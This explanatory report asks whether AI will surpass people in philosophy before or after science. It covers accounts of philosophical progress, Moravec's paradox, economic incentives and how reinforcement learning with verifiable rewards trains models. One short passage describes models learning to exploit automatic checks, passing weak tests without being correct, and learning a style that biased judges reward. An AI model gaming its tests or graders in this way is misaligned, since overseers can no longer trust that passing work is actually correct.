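# Will AI automate science before philosophy? The order in which machines may surpass people in intellectual fields

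## The question and what it means to surpass people in a field

People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about the order in which machines will surpass humans in intellectual fields. Many expect it to happen in mathematics, programming and natural science before philosophy. Others expect it to happen in philosophy at the same time as in the sciences, or before the sciences that need laboratories. In this report, philosophy means inquiry into questions such as what makes an action wrong, what people can know and how a rational person should choose, mostly in the analytic tradition, which works through explicit argument.

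The order matters because science gives people new abilities, and much of philosophy concerns what they ought to do. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, warned in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that a powerful AI with wrong philosophical ideas would likely cause waste on an astronomical scale. One open question he mentions is whether moral concern should extend to insects and learning algorithms. It would be a problem if a society could run a billion copies of a program before anyone knew whether the program could suffer. The order also matters to forecasters, because machines will not surpass people at everything until they do so in the last remaining field.

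### Tasks, jobs and the pace of a field

To surpass people in a field is to do the field's work better than its leading human practitioners. "The field's work" can mean a single task, such as proving a given theorem, or a whole occupation, such as everything a mathematician or a biologist does in a year. It can also mean the field's progress, in which case machines surpass people once they advance the field faster than its best people can. An argument that switches between these meanings can appear to support almost any order of fields.

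In mathematics, doing one task better than people is different from doing the whole job better, and both are different from speeding up progress in the field. Pocket calculators have been better than every mathematician at long division for half a century, and nobody concluded that machines had surpassed mathematicians. Proving a stated theorem is far more demanding, but it is still one task. Mathematicians also choose which conjecture deserves five years of work, invent definitions, referee papers and teach students. A machine could prove ten thousand theorems that nobody wanted without advancing the field, or it could be very bad at most of the job and still greatly speed up progress by completing the one step that held everybody up.

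Natural science already shows a gap between performing single tasks and doing the rest of a scientist's work. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, credit AI with remarkable contributions to protein design, materials discovery and the design of experiments, but hold that moving from powerful tools to autonomous scientists is as much a conceptual problem as a technical one. Governments are aiming at more than single tasks. According to Buccella (2026), in *AI cannot automate science*, the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration announced in November 2025, is to build AI agents that test hypotheses and "automate research workflows". Such automation may not speed science up. *How AI could slow scientific progress* notes that research spending by the seven largest funding countries rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021, and that the number of people publishing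 papers also rose steeply, but that neither increase guarantees faster progress. Some papers change the direction of a science, but most make small improvements to known results. Before plate tectonics, geologists were working out the effects of a cooling Earth, and more papers on that subject would not have helped them much.

Philosophy appears to show the opposite pattern. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, ranks the answers of current models below those of doctoral students and professional philosophers but above those of most undergraduates. This is his impression, and he didn't test it. Yet Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, expect AI tools to increase philosophical progress significantly, with an effect on the field that could be comparable to that of the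 advent of writing. Both claims could be true, because a tool that is worse at philosophy than professionals might still find an objection that everyone overlooked or a forgotten article that already made the point.

The order of the fields depends on what "surpass" means. On single tasks, mathematics and parts of science look likely to lead. If the measure is how much a field speeds up, philosophy might lead, because philosophers could work faster with a cheap, always available AI critic while biologists with an excellent protein model still wait for their cell cultures. If the measure is the whole occupation, a bench biologist, whose work needs hands, might be surpassed later than a philosopher, whose work is mostly reading, writing and talking. None of these is a forecast. A field that only speeds up with AI tools has not yet been surpassed, since people still direct the work.

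### What counts as success

Mathematicians have the clearest standard. Wei Dai notes that they can settle any dispute by producing a proof, with perhaps a couple more rounds while people find and repair its flaws. But Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that a proof from a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, even if a computer verifies it or people check it. If they are right, a machine could be correct about every theorem and still fall short of what mathematicians do. They and their opponents could still agree on whether a given proof passes the check, whereas philosophers usually can't count on that kind of agreement.

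A confirmed prediction is the obvious mark of success in natural science, and a good but incomplete one. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* imagines a system that learned from electromagnetic measurements and predicted the results perfectly, but would never have found radio. Scientists also count some false theories as advances. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton's *Thinking about Progress* gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus at fixed distances. The model is strictly speaking false, but it was clearly an improvement on the older "plum pudding" model, which spread the electrons evenly through a positively charged mass. Experiments still constrain the argument, because a theory that keeps predicting the wrong measurements loses supporters.

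The equivalent in philosophy, on the standard view, is finding true answers to philosophical questions. Hannon and Nguyen (2022), in *Understanding philosophy*, say that by this measure the discipline is "an embarrassing failure". They also raise the puzzle that hiring committees do not seem to care whether a candidate's views are true. The usual evidence for failure is a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, in which the most popular view on 23 of the 30 questions had less than 60 per cent support.

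Optimists have replies to this, several of which Dellsén and colleagues collect. One is that philosophers write about what they disagree on and leave out what they have settled. Another, from the philosopher Daniel Stoljar, is that old problems do get solved, but new ones take on their names. On his view, the mind-body problem Descartes faced has been solved, and a different problem now goes by the same name. These replies have some force. They also show that the dispute over how much progress philosophy makes is partly about what progress is. That question belongs to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, what its methods are and how it advances.

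Suppose a machine produces a complete and true theory of when lying is wrong, but its argument runs to forty thousand pages and no one can follow it. Whether the machine has surpassed moral philosophers depends on whether surpassing them requires only finding the true theory or also giving an argument people can understand.

Dellsén, Lawler and Norton borrow four accounts of progress from the study of science, and the accounts differ on whether this machine has advanced philosophy. The first is truthlikeness, on which a field progresses when the theories it accepts come closer to the whole truth. A theory's truthlikeness depends on how informative it is as well as how accurate. "The Earth is a sphere" is strictly false, but it is more truthlike than "the Earth is not flat", which is true but nearly empty. On this account, the machine has advanced philosophy as soon as philosophers accept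 its theory, whatever their reasons.

On the knowledge account that is too easy, because progress means adding to what a field knows. Knowledge requires justification, so philosophers would need good grounds for believing the theory. It is unclear whether the machine's word would be enough. People often take the word of physicists, but many philosophers think it odd to believe a philosophical thesis because an expert said so. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) partly defends the practice, arguing that relying on other philosophers' testimony is more common and more reasonable than sceptics allow, at least within a shared research programme. If a second, equally able machine reached the opposite conclusion about lying, the first machine's word would be a much weaker reason to believe its theory.

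The problem-solving account measures progress by the number and importance of the problems that remain unsolved, as the research tradition itself judges them. The machine succeeds on this account if philosophers are satisfied that the problem of lying is closed. A field can also make progress by dropping a question. Physicists before Newton worried about how gravity could act at a distance, and Newton's successors stopped treating this as a problem, which counts as progress on this account. A machine could therefore succeed by convincing everybody that the question about lying was never worth asking, which is some reason to doubt the account.

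The fourth account defines progress as understanding. *What Is Philosophical Progress?*, by Dellsén, Firing and colleagues, develops a version for philosophy. On this view, philosophers make progress when they put people in a position to understand more, and understanding something means accurately and fully representing what it depends on and what depends on it. A machine that wrote one page with a helpful distinction would therefore contribute more than forty thousand unreadable pages, which put nobody in that position.

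Some philosophers reject truth as the measure altogether. Helen Beebee holds that philosophers work out which sets of views are coherent and survive examination, but don't go on to pick the correct one. According to the University of Leeds' *What is the point of philosophy?*, each of the rival theories is viable on its own terms and there is "no hope of figuring out which is the true theory". On Beebee's view, the machine's theory of lying would be no better for being true. It would be one more position among many, and a machine that set out every position, with its strengths and weaknesses, would be the better philosopher. Hers is probably a minority view, since an overwhelming majority of philosophers in a 2020 survey cited by Dellsén and colleagues said that the discipline aims at truth, knowledge or understanding. But the forty thousand pages could achieve one of those aims without achieving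 the others.

Dellsén and colleagues explain that if we count every kind of contribution, including true answers, better arguments, clearer concepts, new questions and good counterexamples, we can't make comparisons without a way to weigh one kind against another. We would need to know, for example, how many sharp distinctions equal one refuted theory. If a machine were better than philosophers at raising objections but worse at devising new theories, we couldn't say whether it had surpassed them without such weights.

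It also matters whose understanding or knowledge counts. In the debate about science, some say that most scientists must come to know a thing, while others say that the scientific community can know it as a body. The philosopher Herman Cappelen has a looser standard. He compares philosophers to people searching a haystack for a gold coin, who have found it as long as one of them has. These accounts were not designed to settle whether a machine that finds the coin counts as one of the searchers. Someone also has to recognise the coin. In an interview with Adelstein, the research organisation Forethought raised the question of whether people could even tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy.

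In practice, "surpassed in philosophy" will usually mean that expert philosophers rate a machine's work above that of their best colleagues. This standard is usable, but it measures how good the arguments seem to humans and leaves open whether the conclusions are true.

### How a language model learns

The disagreement about order is partly about how language models are trained. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, developers run an enormous body of text through the program. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment), and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After trillions of these small corrections, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including proofs and philosophy papers. It has learned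 what people tend to write, which only partly overlaps with what is correct.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a verifier scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The verifier can be a proof checker (a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules), a set of tests for computer code, a laboratory experiment, a human judge or another AI model.

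Verifiers vary widely in speed, cost and reliability. For an algebra problem with a known answer, the model might make sixty-four attempts, of which five are correct. Checking takes a fraction of a second, and training strengthens whatever produced those five, without anyone having to explain to the model how to do algebra. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits verifiable tasks, meaning those whose answers can be checked quickly, cheaply and reliably. An essay on the wrongness of lying has no answer key, so a human or another model has to grade it, and training pushes the model towards whatever that grader rates highly.

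Training also leaves a model exposed to distribution shift, in which it has to handle cases unlike those it was trained on. A model that has learned to recognise cows from photographs of cows in fields may fail on a cow on a beach. People can sometimes notice that a case is strange, feel confused and start to reason about it, and Wei Dai thinks that much of philosophy consists in doing this. In 2019 he wrote that machine-learning systems extrapolate "in an essentially random way". That is too strong for today's language models, which carry a good deal over from familiar cases to new ones. But when a question really is new, there may be nobody who can say whether the model carried over the right things.

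### Where people stand

Four positions on the order come up repeatedly. Wei Dai suspects that philosophy will come late, because people understand the methods of mathematics and science far better than those of philosophy. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out the case that philosophy could be automated alongside science if the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson is right that philosophy is itself a science, since AI systems that can automate the other sciences could then automate philosophy too. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophy could move ahead of laboratory science, because philosophers need no physical experiments. The fourth position is that neither will be fully automated. Buccella holds that the authority of science depends on shared human goals and experiences, and anyone who thinks philosophy exists for the sake of human understanding can make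 a similar argument about philosophy.

*Rethinking research*, from King's College London, presents a milder version of the last position, in which full automation of science is perhaps technically possible but neither realistic nor desirable.

These people are answering different questions. Buccella is asking whether machines will replace scientists, and she could keep her view even if machines outperformed people at every separate laboratory task. Wei Dai doubts whether machines will be competent at philosophy at all by the time they are competent at science. Bentham's Bulldog's argument from experiments is about speed, and he acknowledges that it does not establish competence. He and Wei Dai could both be right if machines are slow to become competent at philosophy but then make very fast progress in it.

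## Predicting the order from evolution and from money

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed one of the best-known theories about the order in which machines would match human skills. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could play checkers or take intelligence tests about as well as an adult, but that it was difficult or impossible to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. This pattern, that what people find hard is easy for machines and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox.

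Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, whereas abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", in a passage that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Natural selection has had so long to improve the way people catch a ball that catching one feels effortless, but an engineer has to reproduce all the hidden machinery that makes it look easy. Long division is a simple task that feels hard because human brains are badly suited to it.

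### Moravec's landscape

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compared human skills to a slowly flooding landscape. Higher ground stands for skills people are better at, and the water level stands for what computers can do. He put arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. By 1998 the lowlands had been under water for decades and the flood had reached the foothills. He expected it to cover the peaks by about 2048.

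He held that the water rises as fast as computers improve. Robot vision programs needed about a billion instructions per second to do what a human retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take about a hundred trillion instructions per second. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

As of October 2026, the broad order has held up fairly well. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Theorem proving took longer than its place beside chess would suggest. Moravec could already point to a program that in 1996 proved an algebra conjecture mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years, but machines took over 25 more years to become good at proving theorems across mathematics.

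Machines have made uneven progress in movement and social interaction. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50:26, as WAM's *Humanoid robot shatters human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reports, against a human record of 57:20. But according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026), only about 40 per cent of the robots in the race ran without remote control, and the winner needed help getting up after a collision near the finish. In August another robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58, then hit the padded barrier at the end and fell over. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) quotes China's *People's Daily* as saying that housekeeping and care robots are still in a pilot phase. Machines have therefore surpassed people at running fast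 in a straight line, but they are still well behind at most of what people do with their legs and hands. In social interaction, fluent text conversation arrived long before a competent household robot.

Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is much use as a guide, because nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is, and others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. AI researchers find neither kind interesting, so they discuss the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly argues that human and machine difficulty are poorly aligned but not opposites. Computer vision is also an awkward case for the paradox. It was a standard example of an old skill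 that machines couldn't match, until they became much better at recognising objects around 2012.

This criticism weakens the slogan about easy and hard more than it weakens the landscape, because in the landscape Moravec committed himself to an order. But most of that order had already happened by 1998. The part he was still predicting was that machines would reach the peaks last, and the deadline for that is two decades away.

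### Which tasks fall last

Ege Erdil (2024) tried to make the paradox more exact in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Erdil thinks that how long ago a skill evolved can't alone explain how hard it is to copy. Basic communication is very old, yet computers pass information to one another far faster than people do.

Erdil starts from computing power. The brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10^14 to 10^16 arithmetic operations per second, and a person has lived for about 10^9 seconds by the age of thirty, so everything they have learned by then took 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Leading AI systems already use at least that much computation in training, and they see far more data. If the brain learned no more efficiently than they do, they would be superhuman. The brain must therefore have better algorithms wherever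 people are still ahead, and he looks to evolution for their origin.

Evolution could not have encoded the skills themselves in the genome, which holds about 400 megabytes by Erdil's estimate, against something like 100 terabytes in the brain's connections. It could only improve the brain's general layout, its way of learning and a few instincts. Such changes are slow, since even antibiotic resistance, which bacteria in a laboratory dish need to survive, can take hundreds of generations to spread. Erdil concludes that the skills hardest to reproduce are old ones that strongly affected how many offspring an animal left. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication does not meet the second, because speaking well is of little use when no one else in the species can understand. Abstract reasoning is too recent, since 100,000 years is only about four thousand human generations.

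People can't observe how strongly natural selection acted on a skill, so Erdil uses how much people differ in it as a proxy. Strong selection leaves people much alike. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Among people with the same amount of training, the bigger the gap between the median person and the best, the earlier he expects machines to take over the task. He expects the last tasks they take over to be those that nearly everyone does about equally well.

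Erdil and Barnett use chess to quantify this in a recorded conversation from 2025. Getting chess programs from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion took roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so a gap that wide suggests that evolution never optimized them for chess. Barnett's contrasting example is assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do and no one does spectacularly well. Erdil admits that there are counterexamples and treats the rule as one signal among many.

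His list of early tasks includes the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels and much of senior management. His late tasks include the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. By 2025 he also emphasized planning and common sense as late skills. A version of the language model Claude could have told a player how to get through the video game Pokémon, but it needed about 72 hours to find its way out of one cave. This is weak evidence about later models, but if planning does turn out to be a late skill, machines could surpass scientists at reasoning tasks some time before they could do a scientist's whole job, which includes keeping a project on course for years.

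### Is philosophy a new skill?

Erdil's essay doesn't mention philosophy, but his rule is easy to apply to it. Written philosophy is less than three thousand years old, and it is hard to believe that being good at it ever helped anyone raise more children. People also seem to differ enormously in philosophical ability, though this is harder to establish than in chess, where ratings come from games won and lost. If the rule is right, machines should surpass people in philosophy early, at about the same time as in mathematics and theoretical physics, and in all three before any science that depends on skilled hands at a laboratory bench. Erdil expects only a lack of good training data to hold up research, and philosophy has that problem too.

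But philosophy may rest on much older abilities. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Almost everyone immediately feels that this would be wrong, and many moral philosophers count that reaction as evidence against any theory that requires the killing. The reaction probably draws on sympathy, fear and a sense of fairness. These feelings are likely to be far older than argument, they mattered to animals that lived in groups, and most people have them to a similar degree, so by Erdil's criteria moral feeling looks more like walking than algebra.

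Narayanan goes further and suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath it. If he is right, mathematics and science also depend on those older abilities, and evolution gives no reason to expect philosophy to come after them. He thinks the important difference is between closed domains such as chess, which have fixed rules, and open ones such as law, where a machine can't get quick and accurate feedback on millions of attempts. On that view, philosophy would come late because it lacks such feedback, rather than because of how human abilities evolved.

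Chess also gives some reason to think that machines can do without the old faculties. Moravec supposed that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to the game, which is far more than anyone uses in deliberate calculation, so Kasparov must have been using parts of the brain that evolved for something else. Deep Blue had nothing like them, and won partly by searching 200 million positions a second. A language model might likewise learn from text what people think about the surgeon, and about thousands of similar cases, without feeling anything.

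The analogy with chess is imperfect because human reactions may be part of the evidence in ethics, whereas a player's feelings about a chess move don't affect whether it wins. A model can repeat the reactions people have written down, but hardly anyone has written down a reaction to merging two copies of a conscious program. To judge whether that would be wrong, the model would have to guess what people would feel after thinking it over. So the evolutionary argument is stronger for the early automation of logic or rational choice theory than for that of ethics.

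### What pays

Money is the other common basis for predicting the order, since developers train their systems for what pays. In Moravec's history, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had so little money that their machines hardly improved. Chess was the main exception, because a famous match was worth millions in free advertising, so computer companies lent their best machines. Oil exploration also had access to large computers because it was profitable. Computers might have surpassed people at chess a good deal later if nobody had cared about the game.

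Something similar may now be happening with locomotion. China put 73.5 billion yuan (about $10.8 billion) into robotics and related AI in 2025, according to La Nación's *Robots superan a humanos en media maratón de Beijing* (2026). The best robot in the 2025 half-marathon took more than two hours and forty minutes, over three times as long as the winning robot in 2026. This doesn't prove that the spending caused the improvement, but machines can evidently improve quickly at a skill that evolved long ago when enough people want them to.

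On the economic argument, developers will automate science and technology before philosophy because a new battery or drug can earn billions and a new theory of personal identity can't. It is hard to dispute that philosophy earns little, but the commercial case for automating science is weaker than it looks. Erdil and Barnett point out that mathematicians and biological researchers receive a tiny share of all wages, and that an AI company could capture only a little of the wider benefit of their discoveries. A developer guided only by wages would automate ordinary office work rather than mathematics. Mathematics gets more attention than its wages would justify, partly because its answers are easy to check and probably also because, like chess, it brings prestige.

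The companies' hiring fits this picture. Epoch AI analysed job postings at the leading laboratories and found that sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 per cent of open roles at Anthropic in a year, and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Many of these jobs involve helping client companies use AI. The laboratories also seek scientific experts, though not always to make discoveries. For example, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes an OpenAI post for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, with a salary of $295,000 to $445,000.

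People who expect philosophy to keep up reply that it will attract money as soon as a lack of philosophy holds up something profitable. There are signs of this. Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers* links the new demand for philosophers to AI's growing power, which makes it more urgent to settle what values a system should have, and recalls Nick Bostrom's 2014 phrase "philosophy with a deadline". Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today’s Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who work on Claude's character at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind, where Shevlin's subjects include machine consciousness. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has claimed that "hundreds of moral philosophers" helped with writing ChatGPT's rules. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports him as saying that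 OpenAI employed them, but Moneywise's word, "consulted", is more plausible.

Some critics suspect the companies of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers for show. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney who once taught Shevlin, told Observer that the firms are hiring people who really probe the issues. But they have hired only a small number. Robert Long, who runs a nonprofit concerned with the wellbeing of AI systems, doubts that these posts alone will much change the job market for philosophers.

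Most of these people also seem to be there to decide how a model should behave rather than to make it good at philosophy. Contract work comes closer to the second aim. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)*, Samuel Elgin describes giving a model a dilemma, usually a moral one, pressing it on the weak points in its argument, and then reporting to the company in writing what went well and what went badly. Another commenter does the same work. So at least one company has paid for expert judgement of philosophical reasoning, which a developer would need to buy to train a model to reason well about philosophy.

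A weakness in the reply about bottlenecks is that a bottleneck attracts money only if someone who can pay notices it. When a drug doesn't work, it fails its trial and the company loses its investment. If a company is wrong about whether its programs can suffer, its sales may not change, and the programs are not customers. Companies could therefore fund a good deal of philosophy about how a chatbot should treat its users, but very little about the questions that worry Wei Dai, where a mistake might cost them nothing.

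## How checkable answers speed up training

A company that wanted to pay for better philosophy would still need a way to train a model to do it. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which depends on a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where such programs exist: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games. Apart from formal logic, philosophy is not among them. Philosophy will probably fall behind if training on mathematics makes a model better only at mathematics, but it could benefit, even without checkable answers of its own, if that training improves reasoning in general.

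### One round of training

In each round, the model makes several attempts at a prompt, such as a competition problem whose answer is a whole number. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A program ignores the reasoning and gives one point if the final answer matches the answer key and zero otherwise.

Next, the training procedure compares the attempts with one another. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), each attempt receives a number called its advantage:

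advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58.

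The procedure then adjusts the model to make every word of the two right attempts slightly more likely and every word of the six wrong ones slightly less likely. It usually limits how far a single update can move these probabilities. A right attempt may contain a useless step, which the update also strengthens, but over many attempts the effects on useless steps tend to cancel out, leaving the useful steps strengthened.

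A correct attempt affects training more when correct attempts are rare. If one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with about +0.38 each when seven are right. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Even a perfect proof checker therefore doesn't help train a model on a conjecture the model never proves.

The method requires checking a very large number of answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of modest size for 200 rounds, each with 512 mathematics problems and sixteen attempts per problem. That makes about 1.6 million answers. A philosopher who graded one essay an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 800 years to grade that many.

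### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims are far harder to check than to make. Anyone can recommend living on bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for people would take years.

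His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Verifiability, as he defines it, has five parts:

1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. A solution takes only seconds to check.
3. Many solutions can be checked at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
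5. Solutions can be ranked from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing.

Wei does not score whole fields. The ratings below are the author's own application of his conditions.

| Condition | Mathematics | Programming | Laboratory biology | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | High | High if the program's purpose is clear | Fairly high once others repeat the result | Low |
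| Speed | High with an answer key or a formal proof, low for a long proof in prose | High | Low: days to years | High for a model's grade, low for an expert's |
| Many checks at once | High | High | Low to medium: needs equipment and materials | High for models, low for experts |
| Little noise | High | Medium: tests miss some faults | Medium: samples and conditions vary | Low |
| Ranking | Low for one answer, better over many | Medium: share of tests passed | High: many results are quantities | Low to medium: graders can rank essays but often disagree |

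Biology and ethics are both hard to train AI on, but for different reasons. Biology experiments can be slow and expensive, but with enough time and repetition they usually produce an answer that other biologists accept. In ethics, a language model can grade a thousand essays in a few hours, but more time or money may never settle whether the grades were right.

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Somebody has to write the answer key to a mathematics contest or the tests for a programming exercise, but after that, checking takes almost no effort. Biologists can similarly store old experimental results and ask a model to predict them. An answer key for ethics would have to consist of cases on which people already agree, such as the surgeon who kills a visitor for his organs, and people need a machine's help least with those cases.

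Better tools can also make answers easier to check. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, notes that mathematicians already check machine-written proofs with formal software and that programmers use tests. He predicts that other documents will soon come with checklists on which several language models confirm that the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. These would help philosophers find contradictions quickly, though a consistent moral theory can still be false.

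The law is a good rule of thumb, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. Wei mainly supports it by noting that most of the tests AI researchers have proposed are easy to check and that machines have since solved them. He also says it would be difficult for a hard-to-check test to become popular. So there are few well-known tests of that kind to compare with, and machines might have improved at hard-to-check tasks too without anyone measuring it. Wei also calls the relationship "proportional" without measuring it.

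### What an unreliable judge costs

Suppose a judge, who may be a person or another model, compares two essays and picks the better one with probability p. Count a vote for the better essay as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1. The average vote is then d = 2p − 1, and the variance of a single vote, which is the square of its standard deviation, is 1 − d². Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n. For any chosen level of confidence, the number of votes needed is therefore proportional to

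(1 − d²) / d²

Suppose a correct judgement counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. For the expected average to be two standard deviations above zero, a judge who is right 95 per cent of the time needs to make about one judgement, while a judge who is right 55 per cent of the time needs to make about 400. If each judgement takes an expert an hour, the less accurate judge needs ten weeks of full-time work for a single comparison. Training averages over many rewards in a broadly similar way, so a developer with a poor judge needs many more attempts to get the same improvement.

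Even the checks in mathematics and programming make mistakes, but researchers have ways to compensate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to correct rewards for how often a verifier accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. The method improved training on reasoning tasks with both artificial and real errors. But it depends on knowing these error rates roughly, and estimating them requires a better check to compare the verifier with, which nobody has in ethics.

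The calculation above also assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. If they all prefer confident prose to careful prose, they will all make the same mistake, and averaging their verdicts will make the developer more certain of the wrong one. Even if the errors of any two judges have a correlation of only 0.1, averaging any number of judges is no more accurate than averaging ten independent ones. The correlation could be much higher among copies of a single language model, or among philosophers who went to the same few graduate schools.

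Training makes a bias that judges share worse, because if they like confident prose, the model will learn to write it. Models can also learn to exploit automatic checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of programs that pass weak tests without being correct. A programmer who discovers this can write a better test, but a philosopher who suspects that the judges share a bias may be unable to prove it to them.

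### What the training changes

How much of the training carries over to other fields depends partly on what the model learns from it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the example of a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem in only 0.24 per cent of attempts, so it seems unable to do it. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70 per cent, it solves the problem in 16.8 per cent of attempts. The model then seems to have acquired a new skill, although it could already do every step some of the time. Philosophers may use some of the same steps, such as dividing a question into cases or looking for a counterexample.

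To test whether training adds abilities or mainly brings out existing ones, Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Qwen3-14B, an openly available model from Alibaba, got about 16 per cent right with one attempt before training and 33 per cent after on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school pupils. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 90 per cent of the problems before training but only 83 per cent after. Training made the model much better at producing solutions it could already find occasionally, but it apparently lost a few rare ones.

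A different result came from a puzzle called BoxNet, which the untrained model seldom solved. Mathematical training raised its score from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. In a separate comparison, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in sixteen attempts by the untrained one, though sixteen attempts could easily miss a strategy the model rarely uses. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that, in arithmetic, training changed which answers the model gave but not how it internally represented errors in reasoning. This narrower finding fits the first result better.

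If training mostly brings out what a model has already learned from text, the prospects for automating philosophy look better. That text includes a great deal of philosophy, and practice in mathematics might bring out some philosophical ability. Several groups have measured how far such transfer goes.

### Transfer to other fields

In fields with automatic checks, skills learned on one set of tasks often carry over well to others. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a large coding model on only 1,700 programming tasks built by experts. The model improved on all six outside tests, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points, and its success rate at building software projects that take several hours rose from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20. Transfer between mathematics and programming is less consistent. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that training in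 either field improved the other, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematical training helped with puzzles and often made programming worse.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic result outside these fields. They tested more than twenty public models and found that most that had become good at mathematics had not improved elsewhere. The exceptions were mainly models trained by reinforcement learning, while models trained to imitate written solutions often became worse at other things. To check this, they trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone with each method. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 13 to 55.7 per cent and improved its results on every other test they reported, including conversation and common sense.

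Cheng and colleagues later trained the same model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 problems from the same collection. The table gives percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Huan and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng and colleagues, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
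| Planning | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
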